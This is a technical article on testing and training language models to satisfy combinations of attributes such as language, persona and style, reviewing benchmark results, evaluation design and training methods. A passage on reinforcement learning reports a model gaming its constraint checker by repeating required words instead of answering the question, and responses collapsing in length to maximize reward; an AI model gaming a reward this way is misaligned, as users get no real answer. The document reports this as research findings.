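Zhong and colleagues tested four types of method. In joint training, one model learns from texts with all their labels. The study's version of CTRL, for example, fine-tunes a model with control codes for every attribute. In separate training, the developer builds a module for each attribute and combines the modules when generating text. The third type leaves the language model unchanged and uses a classifier to steer its choice of words. For the fourth, the researchers gave two chat-era language models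 five examples in the prompt, without training them.

The eight trained or steered methods used GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. The two prompted models, LLaMA-2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, date from 2023. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing splits and methods than for predicting how a current assistant would score. Each cell shows accuracy on trained combinations, then on held-out ones, averaged over attributes and collections.

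| Method | One left out | Hard halves | Fewest combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint: CTRL | 78.9 → 75.1% | 77.8 → 70.0% | 77.9 → 65.9% |
| Joint: Contrastive Prefix | 83.8 → 80.4% | 81.2 → 69.8% | 79.9 → 57.6% |
| Joint: DCG | 79.7 → 76.7% | 78.4 → 67.7% | 78.9 → 59.3% |
| Joint: CatPrompt | 64.0 → 60.3% | 60.5 → 48.3% | 62.5 → 46.2% |
| Separate: Dis-Lens | 84.8 → 55.6% | 85.5 → 49.5% | 87.8 → 51.5% |
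| Separate: Prior | 73.6 → 49.9% | 78.2 → 50.1% | 85.2 → 51.7% |
| Steered: Fudge | 59.4 → 42.1% | 57.2 → 41.5% | 58.0 → 40.9% |
| Steered: PPLM | 41.1 → 40.6% | 42.3 → 39.6% | 43.1 → 40.2% |
| Prompted: LLaMA-2 | 62.6 → 40.8% | 63.0 → 42.1% | 62.8 → 43.0% |
| Prompted: GPT-3.5 | 56.6 → 49.2% | 57.1 → 49.8% | 56.6 → 49.5% |

A model that ignores its condition still gets some attributes right by chance, so these percentages need a baseline. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, put chance accuracy on Fyelp at about 42.5 percent, the average of 50 percent for each two-valued attribute and 20 percent for cuisine. The same calculation for all four collections gives an average of about 41 percent. PPLM has the smallest gap in the table only because it is near chance even on trained combinations. Fudge and LLaMA-2 fall almost exactly to chance on held-out combinations.

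CTRL's accuracy advantage over chance shrinks by 10 percent when one combination is left out of training, by 21 percent on the hard halves and by 32 percent with the fewest combinations. Dis-Lens loses two thirds of its advantage when one combination is left out. It is more accurate than CTRL on trained combinations, so a team that tested only on those would have chosen the wrong method.

Dis-Lens represents each attribute value as a region in a space of internal vectors and generates text from where the requested regions overlap. Zhong and colleagues plotted these regions after training on four of the eight Mixture combinations. The regions overlapped for the four trained combinations but hardly at all for the other four. The training texts had created the overlaps, so the model had little or no shared region from which to generate text for the untrained combinations.

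Some held-out scores were well below chance. On Amazon with one combination left out, Prior's accuracy on sentiment fell from 83.8 to 25.8 percent. When negative book reviews are left out, for example, every book review in the training data is positive, and the model apparently learns to write positive reviews whenever the topic is books. DCG had a smaller drop in sentiment accuracy on Mixture with the fewest combinations, from 71.6 to 40.3 percent. A below-chance score is a reason to check whether one value nearly always accompanies another in the training data.

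The last two columns of the table differ less than the splits do, because both columns include the same Amazon and Mixture results. On Fyelp and YELP alone, CTRL's held-out accuracy fell from 70.0 percent on the hard halves to 61.9 percent with the fewest combinations. The order of the methods can also change between the splits. On Fyelp, DCG's gap was smaller than CTRL's on the hard halves (2.0 against 5.7 percent) but larger with the fewest combinations (25.9 against 14.0 percent).

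Training on fewer combinations also meant training on fewer texts. The Fyelp models trained on 68,250 texts when one combination was left out, 35,000 in the half splits and 8,750 with the fewest combinations. A shortage of texts probably isn't the main reason CTRL's scores on held-out combinations fell, since its accuracy on trained combinations hardly changed.

The results for the prompted models are a poor guide to how assistants combine attributes. The prompts used codes such as "cuisine-0", so the model had to infer each code's meaning from the examples. All five examples had the requested combination in the trained condition, but in the held-out condition they were a random sample from other combinations. With five cuisines, the requested one would be missing from the examples about a third of the time, so the model would be tested on a new value as well as a new combination.

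### What average accuracy hides

All the scores above are averages over attributes. A response that gets the language, format and style right but the persona and safety level wrong scores 60 percent, even though the user asked for all five.

CTRL's results on the hard halves of Fyelp show how much this matters:

| | Trained | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Gender | 60.3% | 55.4% |
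| Cuisine | 59.5% | 58.9% |
| Tense | 69.4% | 60.0% |
| Average | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| All four, if errors are independent | 22% | 17% |

The average falls by 5.7 percent of its original value, but the estimated chance of getting all four right falls by 22 percent. Averages can also hide the complete loss of one attribute. On YELP with the fewest combinations, CTRL averaged 64.1 percent on held-out combinations, but its accuracy on singular or plural person was 47.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

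Grader errors account for some of the low scores. Zhong and colleagues trained a separate classifier to grade each attribute, and the one for gender correctly labeled only 70.7 percent of real reviews. Real Fyelp reviews would average about 84 percent on this test, so a score of 69 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. A team should run its graders on human-written responses to find this maximum before interpreting a model's score.

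Zhong and colleagues also had three annotators rate how well each text met its whole condition, from 1 to 5. On the hard halves, CTRL's average fell from 3.80 to 3.55 and Dis-Lens's fell from 4.44 to 2.42. The annotators rated only ten texts per collection in each group, but the results agree with the automatic scores.

Bing and Shao reused Fyelp to test models that convert the requested attributes into a small internal code before generating text. One method computes the code by searching for values that the model's own classifiers classify as correct. The search found such values, and the training measurements showed no problem. But the generated text scored between 41.5 and 46.9 percent, about the same as chance, and much of it was repetitive or off topic. A team therefore shouldn't use the same classifier to control a model and to test it.

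The same study warns against testing on a single held-out combination. Classifiers may assign the same default labels to all nonsensical text, and if those labels match the held-out combination, a model that generates nonsense scores well. With a better way of computing the code, four models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters scored from 55.2 to 76.1 percent on one held-out Fyelp combination. The highest score exceeds every Fyelp score for CTRL, but CTRL's leave-one-out score is an average over 40 combinations, so the two aren't directly comparable.

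Some studies count a text as a success only if it matches every requested attribute. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) does this for pairs of attributes and averages the results from three classifiers. Reporting this joint score alongside a score for each attribute shows how often users get everything they asked for and which attribute fails.

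### Too many requirements at once

Small error rates compound even on trained combinations, as in the earlier example with five attributes. If a model meets each of six requirements 90.5 percent of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all six 0.905⁶ ≈ 55 percent of the time.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, tested 36 models on a combination of two familiar tasks that nobody had deliberately left out of training. Each model had to write a sentence using four given words, such as "dog", "catch", "throw" and "frisbee", in a stated order. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, included 98.9 percent of the words but used all four in the right order only about 75 percent of the time.

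As a control, they also prompted the same model without mentioning order. Its sentences then followed the listed order only about 20 percent of the time, so most of its successes came from following the instruction. A team can run the same control by removing one attribute from the condition. If responses are just as casual without the request for casual style, the model writes that way by default, and a high style score isn't evidence that it followed the request.

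#### Adding constraints one at a time

Vasileva's August 2026 study of prompts with one to twelve constraints also shows how the success rate for each constraint falls as a prompt includes more of them. She wrote 36 types of constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs or including a table. Each prompt listed its constraints in random order. A program discarded sets that no response could satisfy, and each constraint's difficulty settings stayed the same regardless of how many constraints the prompt contained. Each model received over 4,500 prompts.

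The average chance of meeting any given constraint followed a simple formula, where k is the number of constraints:

rate = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added constraint therefore lowers the success rate for every constraint in the prompt by about 8 percent of its value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average.

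Joint success falls much faster because the chances of meeting each constraint roughly multiply. The average correlation between failures on different constraints was only 0.067, on a scale where 1 means they always fail together. The few strong correlations came from constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences also breaks any other constraint that requires the correct number.

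Multiplying the success rates for individual constraints only approximates the joint success rate. For eight constraints, the average rate of 41 percent predicts joint success of less than 0.1 percent, but the actual rate was 5.7 percent. Part of the difference arises because the 41 percent is an average over strong and weak models, and over easy and hard prompts. However, GPT-5.5 alone shows the same pattern. Given six constraints, it met each one 85.8 percent of the time, which predicts joint success of 40 percent, and the actual rate was at least 50 percent.

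Testing one constraint at a time is misleading in the opposite direction. GPT-5.5 met single constraints 98.4 percent of the time, and multiplying that rate across six constraints predicts that it would meet all six 91 percent of the time. To learn how often a model satisfies five attributes together, a team should test all five at once instead of multiplying separate scores.

Model rankings also changed with the number of constraints and with whether success was counted by constraint or by prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second on single constraints, with the 90.5 percent used in the example above. Over all prompts, it ranked eleventh by the share of constraints met but third by the share of prompts with every constraint met. Llama 3.1 405B ranked sixth by the first measure and twelfth by the second.

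The Gemini reversal is partly an artefact of how answers were scored. Models had to put their answers between tags, and Gemini did so only 47 percent of the time. When the tags were missing, the checker scored the whole output, including any reasoning, which often made many constraints fail at once. Llama always used the tags, so its fall in the ranking is better evidence that a model can be good at satisfying individual constraints but poor at satisfying all of them together. Test settings can also change the ranking substantially. Raising the output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved Claude 4.7 Opus from tenth to second.

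An audit of an earlier version of the test found that about 10 percent of the reported failures were questionable. Often the model had obeyed a rule in the text itself but broken it in a closing note, for example by using the letter "j" to say that the text contained no "j". A team should read a sample of failures before deciding that its model can't combine attributes.

### Designing the test

Trained and held-out test conditions should state the same number of attributes, which means all five in the running example.

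The held-out combinations should also vary in how far they are from the training data. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* measures this distance by how many attribute values a combination shares with its nearest trained combination. In its more than 5,000 training runs on images, which kept the number of training images and combinations fixed, accuracy usually rose with the number of shared values. Earlier studies used anything from one shared value to all but one, so their results aren't directly comparable.

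For the 18,000 combinations, a team could use three groups of 60:

- Trained combinations, as a control.
- Held-out combinations in which every pair of values appears somewhere in training.
- Held-out combinations with a pair that appears nowhere in training.

The last group requires planning, because a good training list includes every pair. The team could withhold one persona from each of the 20 languages, so that each persona loses two languages. This removes 20 × 90 = 1,800 combinations from the training data, but every language still appears with nine personas. The team can then test three combinations for each withheld pair. It should also check that the removal hasn't eliminated other pairs, such as German with the child safety level.

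This test measures only interactions between language and persona. If the team is more concerned about persona and safety level, it should withhold some of those pairs instead. After the test, the team can retrain the model for release with the withheld combinations included.

#### A baseline for difficulty

Held-out combinations may simply be harder than trained ones. To check, the team should run the same test on the model as it was before it saw any of the team's combinations. Suppose the joint scores are as follows:

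| | Trained combinations | New combinations, familiar pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 48% | 44% |
| After training | 80% | 77% | 65% |
| Gain | 30 points | 29 points | 21 points |

After training, the new pairs score 15 points lower than the trained combinations. They were already 6 points lower before training, so only the other 9 points need explaining. About 70 percent of the gain carried over to new pairs, and nearly all of it carried over to new combinations of familiar pairs. The comparison is less reliable when scores are close to 0 or 100 percent, where there is little room to fall or improve.

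If the team can do two training runs, it can improve the test by swapping the trained and held-out sets in the second run. Each combination then serves as its own control, as in the leave-one-out test. Both sets must include every attribute value, and both runs should use the same number of labels.

The team also has to keep the test separate from its development decisions. If it tries ten training methods and picks the one with the best held-out score, that score will probably be too high. The team can choose the method using one set of held-out combinations and report its score on another.

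#### How many responses to test

To compare two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula gives the number of responses needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent takes 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 responses per group. Detecting a fall to 75 percent takes about 1,090 per group, and detecting a fall to 60 percent takes about 80.

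The formula assumes that every response is independent, but responses from the same combination tend to succeed or fail together. If the team tests m responses per combination and the correlation between them is ρ, it needs to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten responses per combination and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The team therefore needs about 550 responses per group, from 55 combinations, which is why the groups above have 60. If the team took 290 responses from only five combinations, they would give as much information as about 43 independent ones. The team can estimate the correlation with a small pilot test.

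More responses to the same prompt add even less. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt, success improved only about two fifths as much as it would have with independent attempts. The models kept making the same mistakes. Each of the ten responses should therefore answer a different prompt, and the right answer to each prompt should depend on the condition. Using the same ten prompts in all three groups keeps the difficulty equal across groups.

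The analysis should treat each combination as one data point, so the team calculates a success rate for each combination and then compares the groups' averages. To estimate the uncertainty, it can draw 60 combinations at random from each group, allowing repeats, recalculate the difference, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives an approximate range for the true difference. For the new pairs, the team should draw whole pairs with all three of their combinations, because combinations from the same pair are likely to fail together.

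If only the new pairs fail, the team can label more pairs of that kind or look for a training method that combines attributes better. If trained combinations fail almost as often, labelling more combinations is unlikely to help, and the team should first improve the attribute that scores lowest when the condition includes all five.

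## Training a model to combine attributes

When a model does well on trained combinations but fails on new pairs, a team can change its training method instead of buying more labels. The methods differ in where the attributes come together:

- With plain instructions, they come together in the prompt. The team writes out every requested value and relies on the model's general ability to follow instructions.
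- In joint training, as with control codes, they come together in the weights.
- With merging, they come together after training. The team trains a small module for each value and adds up the modules that a request needs.
- With a learned operator, the team also trains a module for each value, then trains one extra component to join them.

Plain instructions need no further training, so another method is worth using only if it works better. More elaborate prompting helps little. Vasileva found that having models plan before answering did not increase the number of constraints they could handle at once. Having them check and revise the answer, or make five attempts, increased it by only one or two. She concludes that the only effective remedy is to make models follow each constraint more reliably.

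### Joint training with a penalty for ignored attributes

Zeng and colleagues tested joint training on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Each reply is labeled with its emotion and its act, such as asking a question. Of the 24 combinations of six emotions and four acts, they used 18 for training and held out the other six for testing. With control codes, accuracy on emotion fell from 71.3 percent on trained combinations to 67.3 percent on held-out ones, and accuracy on act fell from 43.2 to 33.5 percent.

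Their method, DCG, leaves the dialogue model's weights unchanged and trains only vectors that are placed before the conversation. A small network produces some of these vectors from the words for the requested values. Every value passes through the same network, so what the network learns from one combination can carry over to another, and a new value needs no parameters of its own.

Ordinary training raises the probability of each reply under its own combination. A model can achieve this while ignoring one of the attributes, so DCG adds a disentanglement loss:

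L = −log( P(r|d, c) / [ P(r|d, c) + Σ P(r|d, c′) ] )

Here r is the reply, d is the conversation so far, and c is the reply's true combination. The sum covers altered combinations c′, each with at least one wrong value. The loss is low when the reply is much more likely under its true combination than under the altered ones.

Suppose a training example is the formal German sentence "Bitte schicken Sie mir den Bericht", and the altered combinations are casual German and formal English. A model that ignores style might give the sentence a probability of 0.010 under both formal and casual German, and 0.001 under formal English. The loss is −log(10/21) = 0.74. If the model lowers the probability under casual German to 0.001, the loss falls to −log(10/12) = 0.18. The ordinary loss depends only on the 0.010, so it is the same in both cases. DCG trains on a weighted average of the two losses.

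In this example, casual German can appear as a condition during training even if the team has no casual German responses. The model then learns one sentence that is wrong for casual German, but none that is right. The penalty can also make a good answer less likely when that answer suits several conditions, as with the earlier question about the capital of France. A team that uses this loss should alter only values that would change the response.

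On the held-out combinations, DCG scored 70.7 percent for emotion and 39.0 percent for act, within half a point of its scores on the combinations it was trained on. Without the disentanglement loss, it scored 60.4 and 38.1 percent, so the loss helped almost entirely with emotion. The original dialogue model, without this training, scored 50.4 and 27.8 percent. The act scores are less certain because the classifier that graded act had a correlation of only 0.39 with human ratings.

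In a second test, the attributes were sentences about the speaker, such as "I've four sisters", and training covered 11,566 combinations of them. Removing the disentanglement loss lowered the score for matching the persona from 30.4 to 28.5 on the researchers' own scale.

DCG's small gap may depend on training with three quarters of the DailyDialog combinations. In the restaurant review tests described earlier, where training covered only 5 of 40 combinations, DCG had a larger gap than plain control codes. The loss helps a model distinguish conditions, but the model still needs varied training data.

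### Practising recombination during training

Zhong and colleagues developed Meta-MCTG, which changes how a jointly trained model updates its weights. They believe that such models fail because they treat a new combination like a similar one from training. A model that has seen positive sports texts only in the past tense may write in the past tense when a user requests the present. Meta-MCTG therefore makes the model practise on recombined conditions throughout training. Each update has five steps:

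1. Draw a batch of training examples, such as formal English and casual German. Draw a second batch that recombines the same values, here casual English and formal German.
2. Compute the loss on the first batch and take a trial step in a copy of the model: θ₁ = θ − a∇L(θ; first batch).
3. Test the copy on the second batch, which gives L(θ₁; second batch).
4. Add the two losses: total = L(θ; first batch) + λL(θ₁; second batch).
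5. Return to the original weights and update them to reduce the total: θ′ = θ − b∇total.

The symbol θ stands for the trainable weights, a and b set the step sizes, and λ sets the importance of the second loss. Both batches come from the training data, so the model does not see the test combinations during training.

This differs from simply training on both batches. If the trial step is small, the second loss is approximately

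L(θ₁; second) ≈ L(θ; second) − a · (g₁ · g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the loss on the two batches. Their product is positive when a step that improves the first batch also improves the second. The update therefore favours weights for which learning formal English and casual German also helps with casual English and formal German.

The researchers applied Meta-MCTG to three joint training methods, including control codes and DCG, on six data splits each. Accuracy on held-out combinations improved in 17 of the 18 cases. The largest gain was 3.64 percentage points, for control codes on the hard halves of the YELP reviews, where accuracy rose from 74.63 to 78.27 percent. The average gain was only about 0.9 points, and 11 of the 18 results changed by less than one point. Accuracy on trained combinations improved in 13 of the 18 cases, so the method did little harm there.

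Training on more attribute combinations may help more than Meta-MCTG. With ordinary training on the same reviews, control codes scored 82.0 percent on held-out combinations when seven of the eight combinations were in training, and 74.6 percent when four were. That difference is twice the largest gain from Meta-MCTG, although the two splits also differ in the number of texts and in what they test. Each Meta-MCTG update also needs at least twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

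Meta-MCTG can't run when each attribute value appears in only one training combination. If the data contain only formal English and casual German, there are no examples of casual English or formal German for the second batch. The problem occurs even if only one attribute has this pattern, as language does in the 20-combination diagonal design, where each language appears once. The 200-combination covering array pairs each language with ten personas, which would provide plenty of examples for the second batch.

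### Merging separately trained modules

A team that trains each value separately needs no labelled combinations at all. The usual module for this is a LoRA adapter, a small correction to a model's weight matrices. The original matrix W stays fixed, and training finds two thin matrices whose product is the correction:

ΔW = BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter, in which B has eight columns and A has eight rows, contains only 65,536. In the running example, 44 adapters, one per value, could in principle serve all 18,000 combinations. To produce casual German, the team would add the German and casual corrections to the same model.

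Each adapter is trained to correct the original model, not one that another adapter has already changed, so two corrections to the same weights can cancel or distort each other. The merging method DARE is meant to reduce this interference. It sets a random share p of each adapter's weights to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so the corrections overlap less and their average size stays the same.

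*Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models* (2025) points out that merging has worked well where each test example involves a single task. A merged model that can translate one text and summarize another might still fail to produce a translated summary. Several of the merging methods in that study, including LoraHub and LM-Cocktail, use examples of the combined task, which a team would have to obtain. A team could instead apply the adapters in turn, so that one writes the answer and the next restyles it, but this takes several passes.

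*New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) proposes a more flexible way to merge. It stacks the adapters' matrices and puts a small trainable matrix G between them:

ΔW = B_stack · G · A_stack

If G is the identity matrix, this is the plain sum of the corrections. With other values in G, what one adapter detects can influence what another changes, so training can adjust how the adapters interact. On Llama 3.2 3B, the method scored 0.783 on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, while the best other method that produces a single set of weights scored 0.605. But each SuperGLUE question tests one task, so the result doesn't show that the merged model can satisfy several conditions in one response.

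Learned prompt vectors can interfere with each other too. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate set of vectors for each emotion and each act, then joined one emotion set to one act set. When they plotted the joined vectors, the 24 combinations fell almost exactly into four groups, one for each act. The emotion, which came first in the sequence, had hardly any effect.

### A token that joins conditions

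In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained a token to combine behaviours. They used 15 behaviours, all of which a program can check, in four categories: language, length in words, format (such as lowercase) and structure (the number of sentences). Each category is in effect an attribute, and the behaviours in it are its values.

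Training has two stages, and the language model's weights stay fixed in both. In the first, each behaviour gets its own steering token, a single vector placed after the user's prompt. The same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher receives the prompt with a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish", while the student receives the prompt with the steering token. Training adjusts the token until the student's probabilities for each next word match the teacher's. Each behaviour has 50,000 training prompts, and its instruction is worded in ten ways so that the token doesn't depend on one phrasing.

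In the second stage, the behaviour tokens also stay fixed, and the team trains only the joining token. The teacher receives two instructions, and the student receives the first behaviour token, the joining token and the second behaviour token. Since nothing else can change, the joining token has to learn something that works for many pairs. An extra penalty keeps its vector at right angles to the behaviour tokens, so that it doesn't come to resemble one of them:

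penalty = Σ cos²(joining token, behaviour token)

Radevski and colleagues withheld four behaviours from the second stage, one per category: German, title case, 70–90 words and three sentences. Each still had its own token from the first stage. Every unseen pair includes at least one behaviour that the joining token has never joined to any other. This is a stricter test than an ordinary held-out combination such as casual German.

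The table gives the share of responses that satisfied every requested behaviour. The responses came from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. "Seen" means the request contains none of the four withheld behaviours.

| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Seen triples | Unseen triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Merged adapters (DARE) | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
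| Steering tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Steering tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| Steering tokens with the joining token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Joining token plus instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |

The joining token clearly learned a general way to combine attributes. Compared with placing tokens side by side, it raised accuracy by 9.6 points on seen pairs and by 14.8 points on unseen pairs, which had more room for improvement. It also worked for triples, although it was trained only on pairs.

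Adding triples to the training made little difference at this size. It raised accuracy from 59.5 to 59.7 percent on unseen triples and from 83.1 to 85.9 percent on seen ones. In the 14-billion-parameter version, it lowered accuracy on unseen triples from 68.0 to 63.9 percent. A team might therefore get most of the benefit from training on pairs alone, at least for attributes as simple as these.

The joining token's advantage over plain instructions is less certain. On unseen pairs, it beat instructions by more than one point on only two of seven models, and it was 2.5 points worse on Gemma3-4B. Four settings of the penalty's weight gave scores between 63.9 and 69.1 percent on Qwen3-4B, with no clear trend, so a difference of a few points may come from training details. Using both the joining token and written instructions was more dependable, beating instructions alone on all seven models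 by 0.3 to 9.6 points on unseen pairs and 2.4 to 12.7 points on unseen triples.

Steering tokens were less reliable than written instructions on longer requests. When the researchers added a fourth behaviour, writing the answer in the data format JSON, the 14-billion-parameter model satisfied all four 53.5 percent of the time with steering tokens, 64.4 percent with instructions and 67.5 percent with both. The steering tokens' accuracy also depended on the order of the four behaviours, with an average gap of 60 percentage points between the best and worst orders. For five attributes, written instructions should probably stay in the prompt.

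As in the tests of Dis-Lens, accuracy on trained combinations was a poor guide to which method was best. The researchers tried several starting points for the joining token on Qwen3-4B, with and without the penalty. Accuracy was always between 93 and 95 percent on seen pairs but ranged from 55.2 to 70.8 percent on unseen pairs.

### Why unseen pairs score lower

Accuracy fell from seen to unseen pairs by 14 points with the joining token and by 19 points with plain instructions. The instructions had no pair training in this experiment, so for them "seen" and "unseen" are only labels for two groups of requests, and their drop must come from the requests themselves. The joining token's drop is therefore not good evidence that it failed to generalize.

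Some attributes conflict with each other. In title case every word begins with a capital, but German normally capitalizes only nouns and the first word of a sentence, so a response in German title case has to break German spelling rules. Radevski and colleagues mention this conflict as a source of difficulty.

The withheld behaviours are also harder individually. With one instruction at a time, Qwen3-8B followed the other 11 behaviours 94.8 percent of the time and the withheld four only 81.6 percent. With steering tokens, the figures were 94.7 and 83.2 percent. If errors are independent, these rates predict the scores for pairs:

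| | One withheld behaviour | Two withheld behaviours | Actual score, all unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.948 × 0.816 = 77% | 0.816² = 67% | 71.8% |
| Joining token | 0.947 × 0.832 = 79% | 0.832² = 69% | 76.9% |

About five in six unseen pairs contain only one withheld behaviour, which gives overall predictions of about 76 percent for instructions and 77 percent for the joining token. The difficulty of the single behaviours therefore accounts for roughly 15 points of the 19-point drop for instructions and nearly all of the drop for the joining token. These estimates are rough because they treat all behaviours within a group as equally difficult, but little of the drop seems to come from missing training pairs.

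Results on seen triples support this conclusion. The joining token was never trained on three behaviours at once, and the same calculation predicts a score of 85 percent (0.947³), close to the actual score of 83.1 percent.

Merged adapters also had no pair training, but they lost 37 points between seen and unseen pairs, nearly twice as many as instructions did. The adapters for the withheld behaviours may have been weak already, or merging may damage difficult behaviours more than easy ones. In either case, a team that wants to use merged adapters should first test each adapter alone.

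A team can run the same calculation on its own model before paying for labels on more combinations. If casual style alone succeeds 80 percent of the time and German alone 95 percent, casual German should succeed about 76 percent of the time if the two don't interact. A score near 76 percent means the team should improve casual style in general. A score of 50 percent would suggest that the two do interact, and then labels for casual German are more likely to help.

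All 15 behaviours are visible on the surface of the text. Personas and safety levels affect what a response says, so this experiment provides no evidence about how well a joining token would work for them.

### Training on more constraints

Because weak individual behaviours cause many of the failures, a team may gain more from training on a wide range of constraints than from a special method for combining them. Pyatkin and colleagues studied this with reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, a program checks which constraints each response meets, and training then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The reward sums the results across the prompt's constraints, so a response that meets four of five still earns partial reward.

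The researchers varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though the two test sets never use more than three at once.

Training on more types of constraint also helped, though the benefit varied. The researchers combined their 29 new types with 5 to 25 types from the IFEval benchmark. Accuracy on IFEval was highest when training included all 25, while accuracy on the 58 unfamiliar types depended much less on the number of IFEval types. When the researchers removed one category at a time, leaving out length limits or required keywords lowered IFEval scores the most, and leaving out letter case or format barely mattered. Evidently only some skills carry over from other constraints, so a team could run the same test on its own attributes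 before deciding which ones to label less.

Training on a wider range of numbers that included the tested range worked as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

#### Preference pairs and reinforcement learning

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with DPO, using the same prompts and checks. They built preference pairs from the outputs of five models, and the preferred response in each pair met every constraint. Starting from the same model, DPO reached 79.7 percent on IFEval and reinforcement learning reached 89.7 percent. The difference was much smaller on the unfamiliar constraints, where DPO reached 29.3 percent and reinforcement learning reached 30.6 percent.

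The preference data may explain part of the difference. The best of the five generators met all the constraints in only 26 percent of cases. Among the fully correct responses, 54 percent came from prompts with a single constraint and only 2 percent from prompts with five, so the hardest prompts produced few usable pairs. A team that generates preference data for complete combinations could have the same problem and should check how many pairs remain for each combination after filtering. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by rewarding partial success, but it needs a reliable check for every attribute.

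#### When the model meets the constraints and ignores the question

A program that checks only the constraints doesn't reward the model for answering well. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt contained a maths problem about the price of flowers and required certain words, including "call" and "shoulder". The trained model only repeated the required words in bold type. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

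The researchers then added a second reward for overall quality. A response that met constraints gained a point if a reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. This restored the AlpacaEval score to 31.6, but accuracy on the unfamiliar constraints was 30 percent, compared with 44.6 percent without the quality reward.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) put the content requirements into the reward. Each task asks for a document on a given topic that meets constraints such as "written in German" and covers specified points. A program checks some requirements, and a language model judges the rest. For comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues. The reward reached its maximum, but the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 and later to 18. Training on the document tasks did not cause a similar collapse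 in length.

On AdvancedIF, a separate test with expert-written criteria, the document tasks raised the score by 0.9 points and the other training lowered it by 1.8. Both changes are small, but the shrinking responses are a clear reason for concern. In the running example, a reward for language, persona and format should also depend on whether the response answers the user's question.

#### Later results on larger models

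Goldstein and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size of the main model in the steering token study. Some of their prompts tie each constraint to a section of the document, and others apply every constraint to the whole text. The scores are averages, and a score of 1 means every response met all its requirements.

| Training data | Score on whole-text prompts | Score on section prompts |
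|---|---|---|
| None | 0.604 | 0.691 |
| Section prompts only | 0.805 | not compared here |
| Whole-text prompts only | not compared here | 0.798 |
| Both | 0.896 | 0.919 |

Training on section prompts alone achieved 69 percent of the improvement on whole-text prompts that training on both types achieved. Training on whole-text prompts alone achieved 47 percent of the corresponding improvement on section prompts. So even in a larger model, practice with constraints in one arrangement carried over only partly to another. The combined set was the same size as the single-type sets, so a team can mix the ways it states conditions without needing more examples. Presenting the easy prompts before the hard ones made no difference.

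Larger models still need such training. None of the nine leading models in the same study, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored above 0.85 on whole-text prompts. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on section prompts but only 0.71 on whole-text ones. The whole-text score is more relevant to the running example because a persona or style applies to the entire response.

*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) provides evidence from image generation on whether simple examples are enough. It compared two models on complex scenes with requirements such as the number of objects. One model was trained on easier scenes and the other on scenes as complex as the test. The model trained on easier scenes achieved 79 percent of the other model's improvement on individual counts, but only 55 percent of its improvement on getting every count in an image right.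 For spatial relations, the figures were 64 and 46 percent.

Training on pairs was enough for the joining token to work on triples, but the image results suggest that pairs may not be enough for much longer lists. A team should therefore include some responses that satisfy all five attributes, even if most of its examples specify fewer.

The number of such examples can be small. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on about 900 examples, each with many criteria written by experts, improved Qwen3-4B's scores on tests it had not trained for. Its score for following system prompts on AdvancedIF rose by 12.4 points. Its score on a test of following an instruction throughout a long conversation rose from 23.6 to 45.7 percent, although every training example had only one turn. The criteria covered whole responses in detail, so 900 simple preference labels would probably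 teach a model less.

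## Safety behaviour across languages, personas and styles

A program can check whether a response is in German or has three sentences, but safety depends on what the response says, and safety labels are often available in only one language. Suppose a team has everyday training data in English and German, but all its examples of refusing dangerous requests are in English. Refusing a dangerous request in German is then a held-out combination. The same problem arises with a new persona or style.

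Safety behaviour includes avoiding toxic language such as threats and insults, refusing harmful requests, and still answering harmless ones. Training in one language can succeed for one of these behaviours and fail for another.

### English training that reduced toxicity in 17 languages

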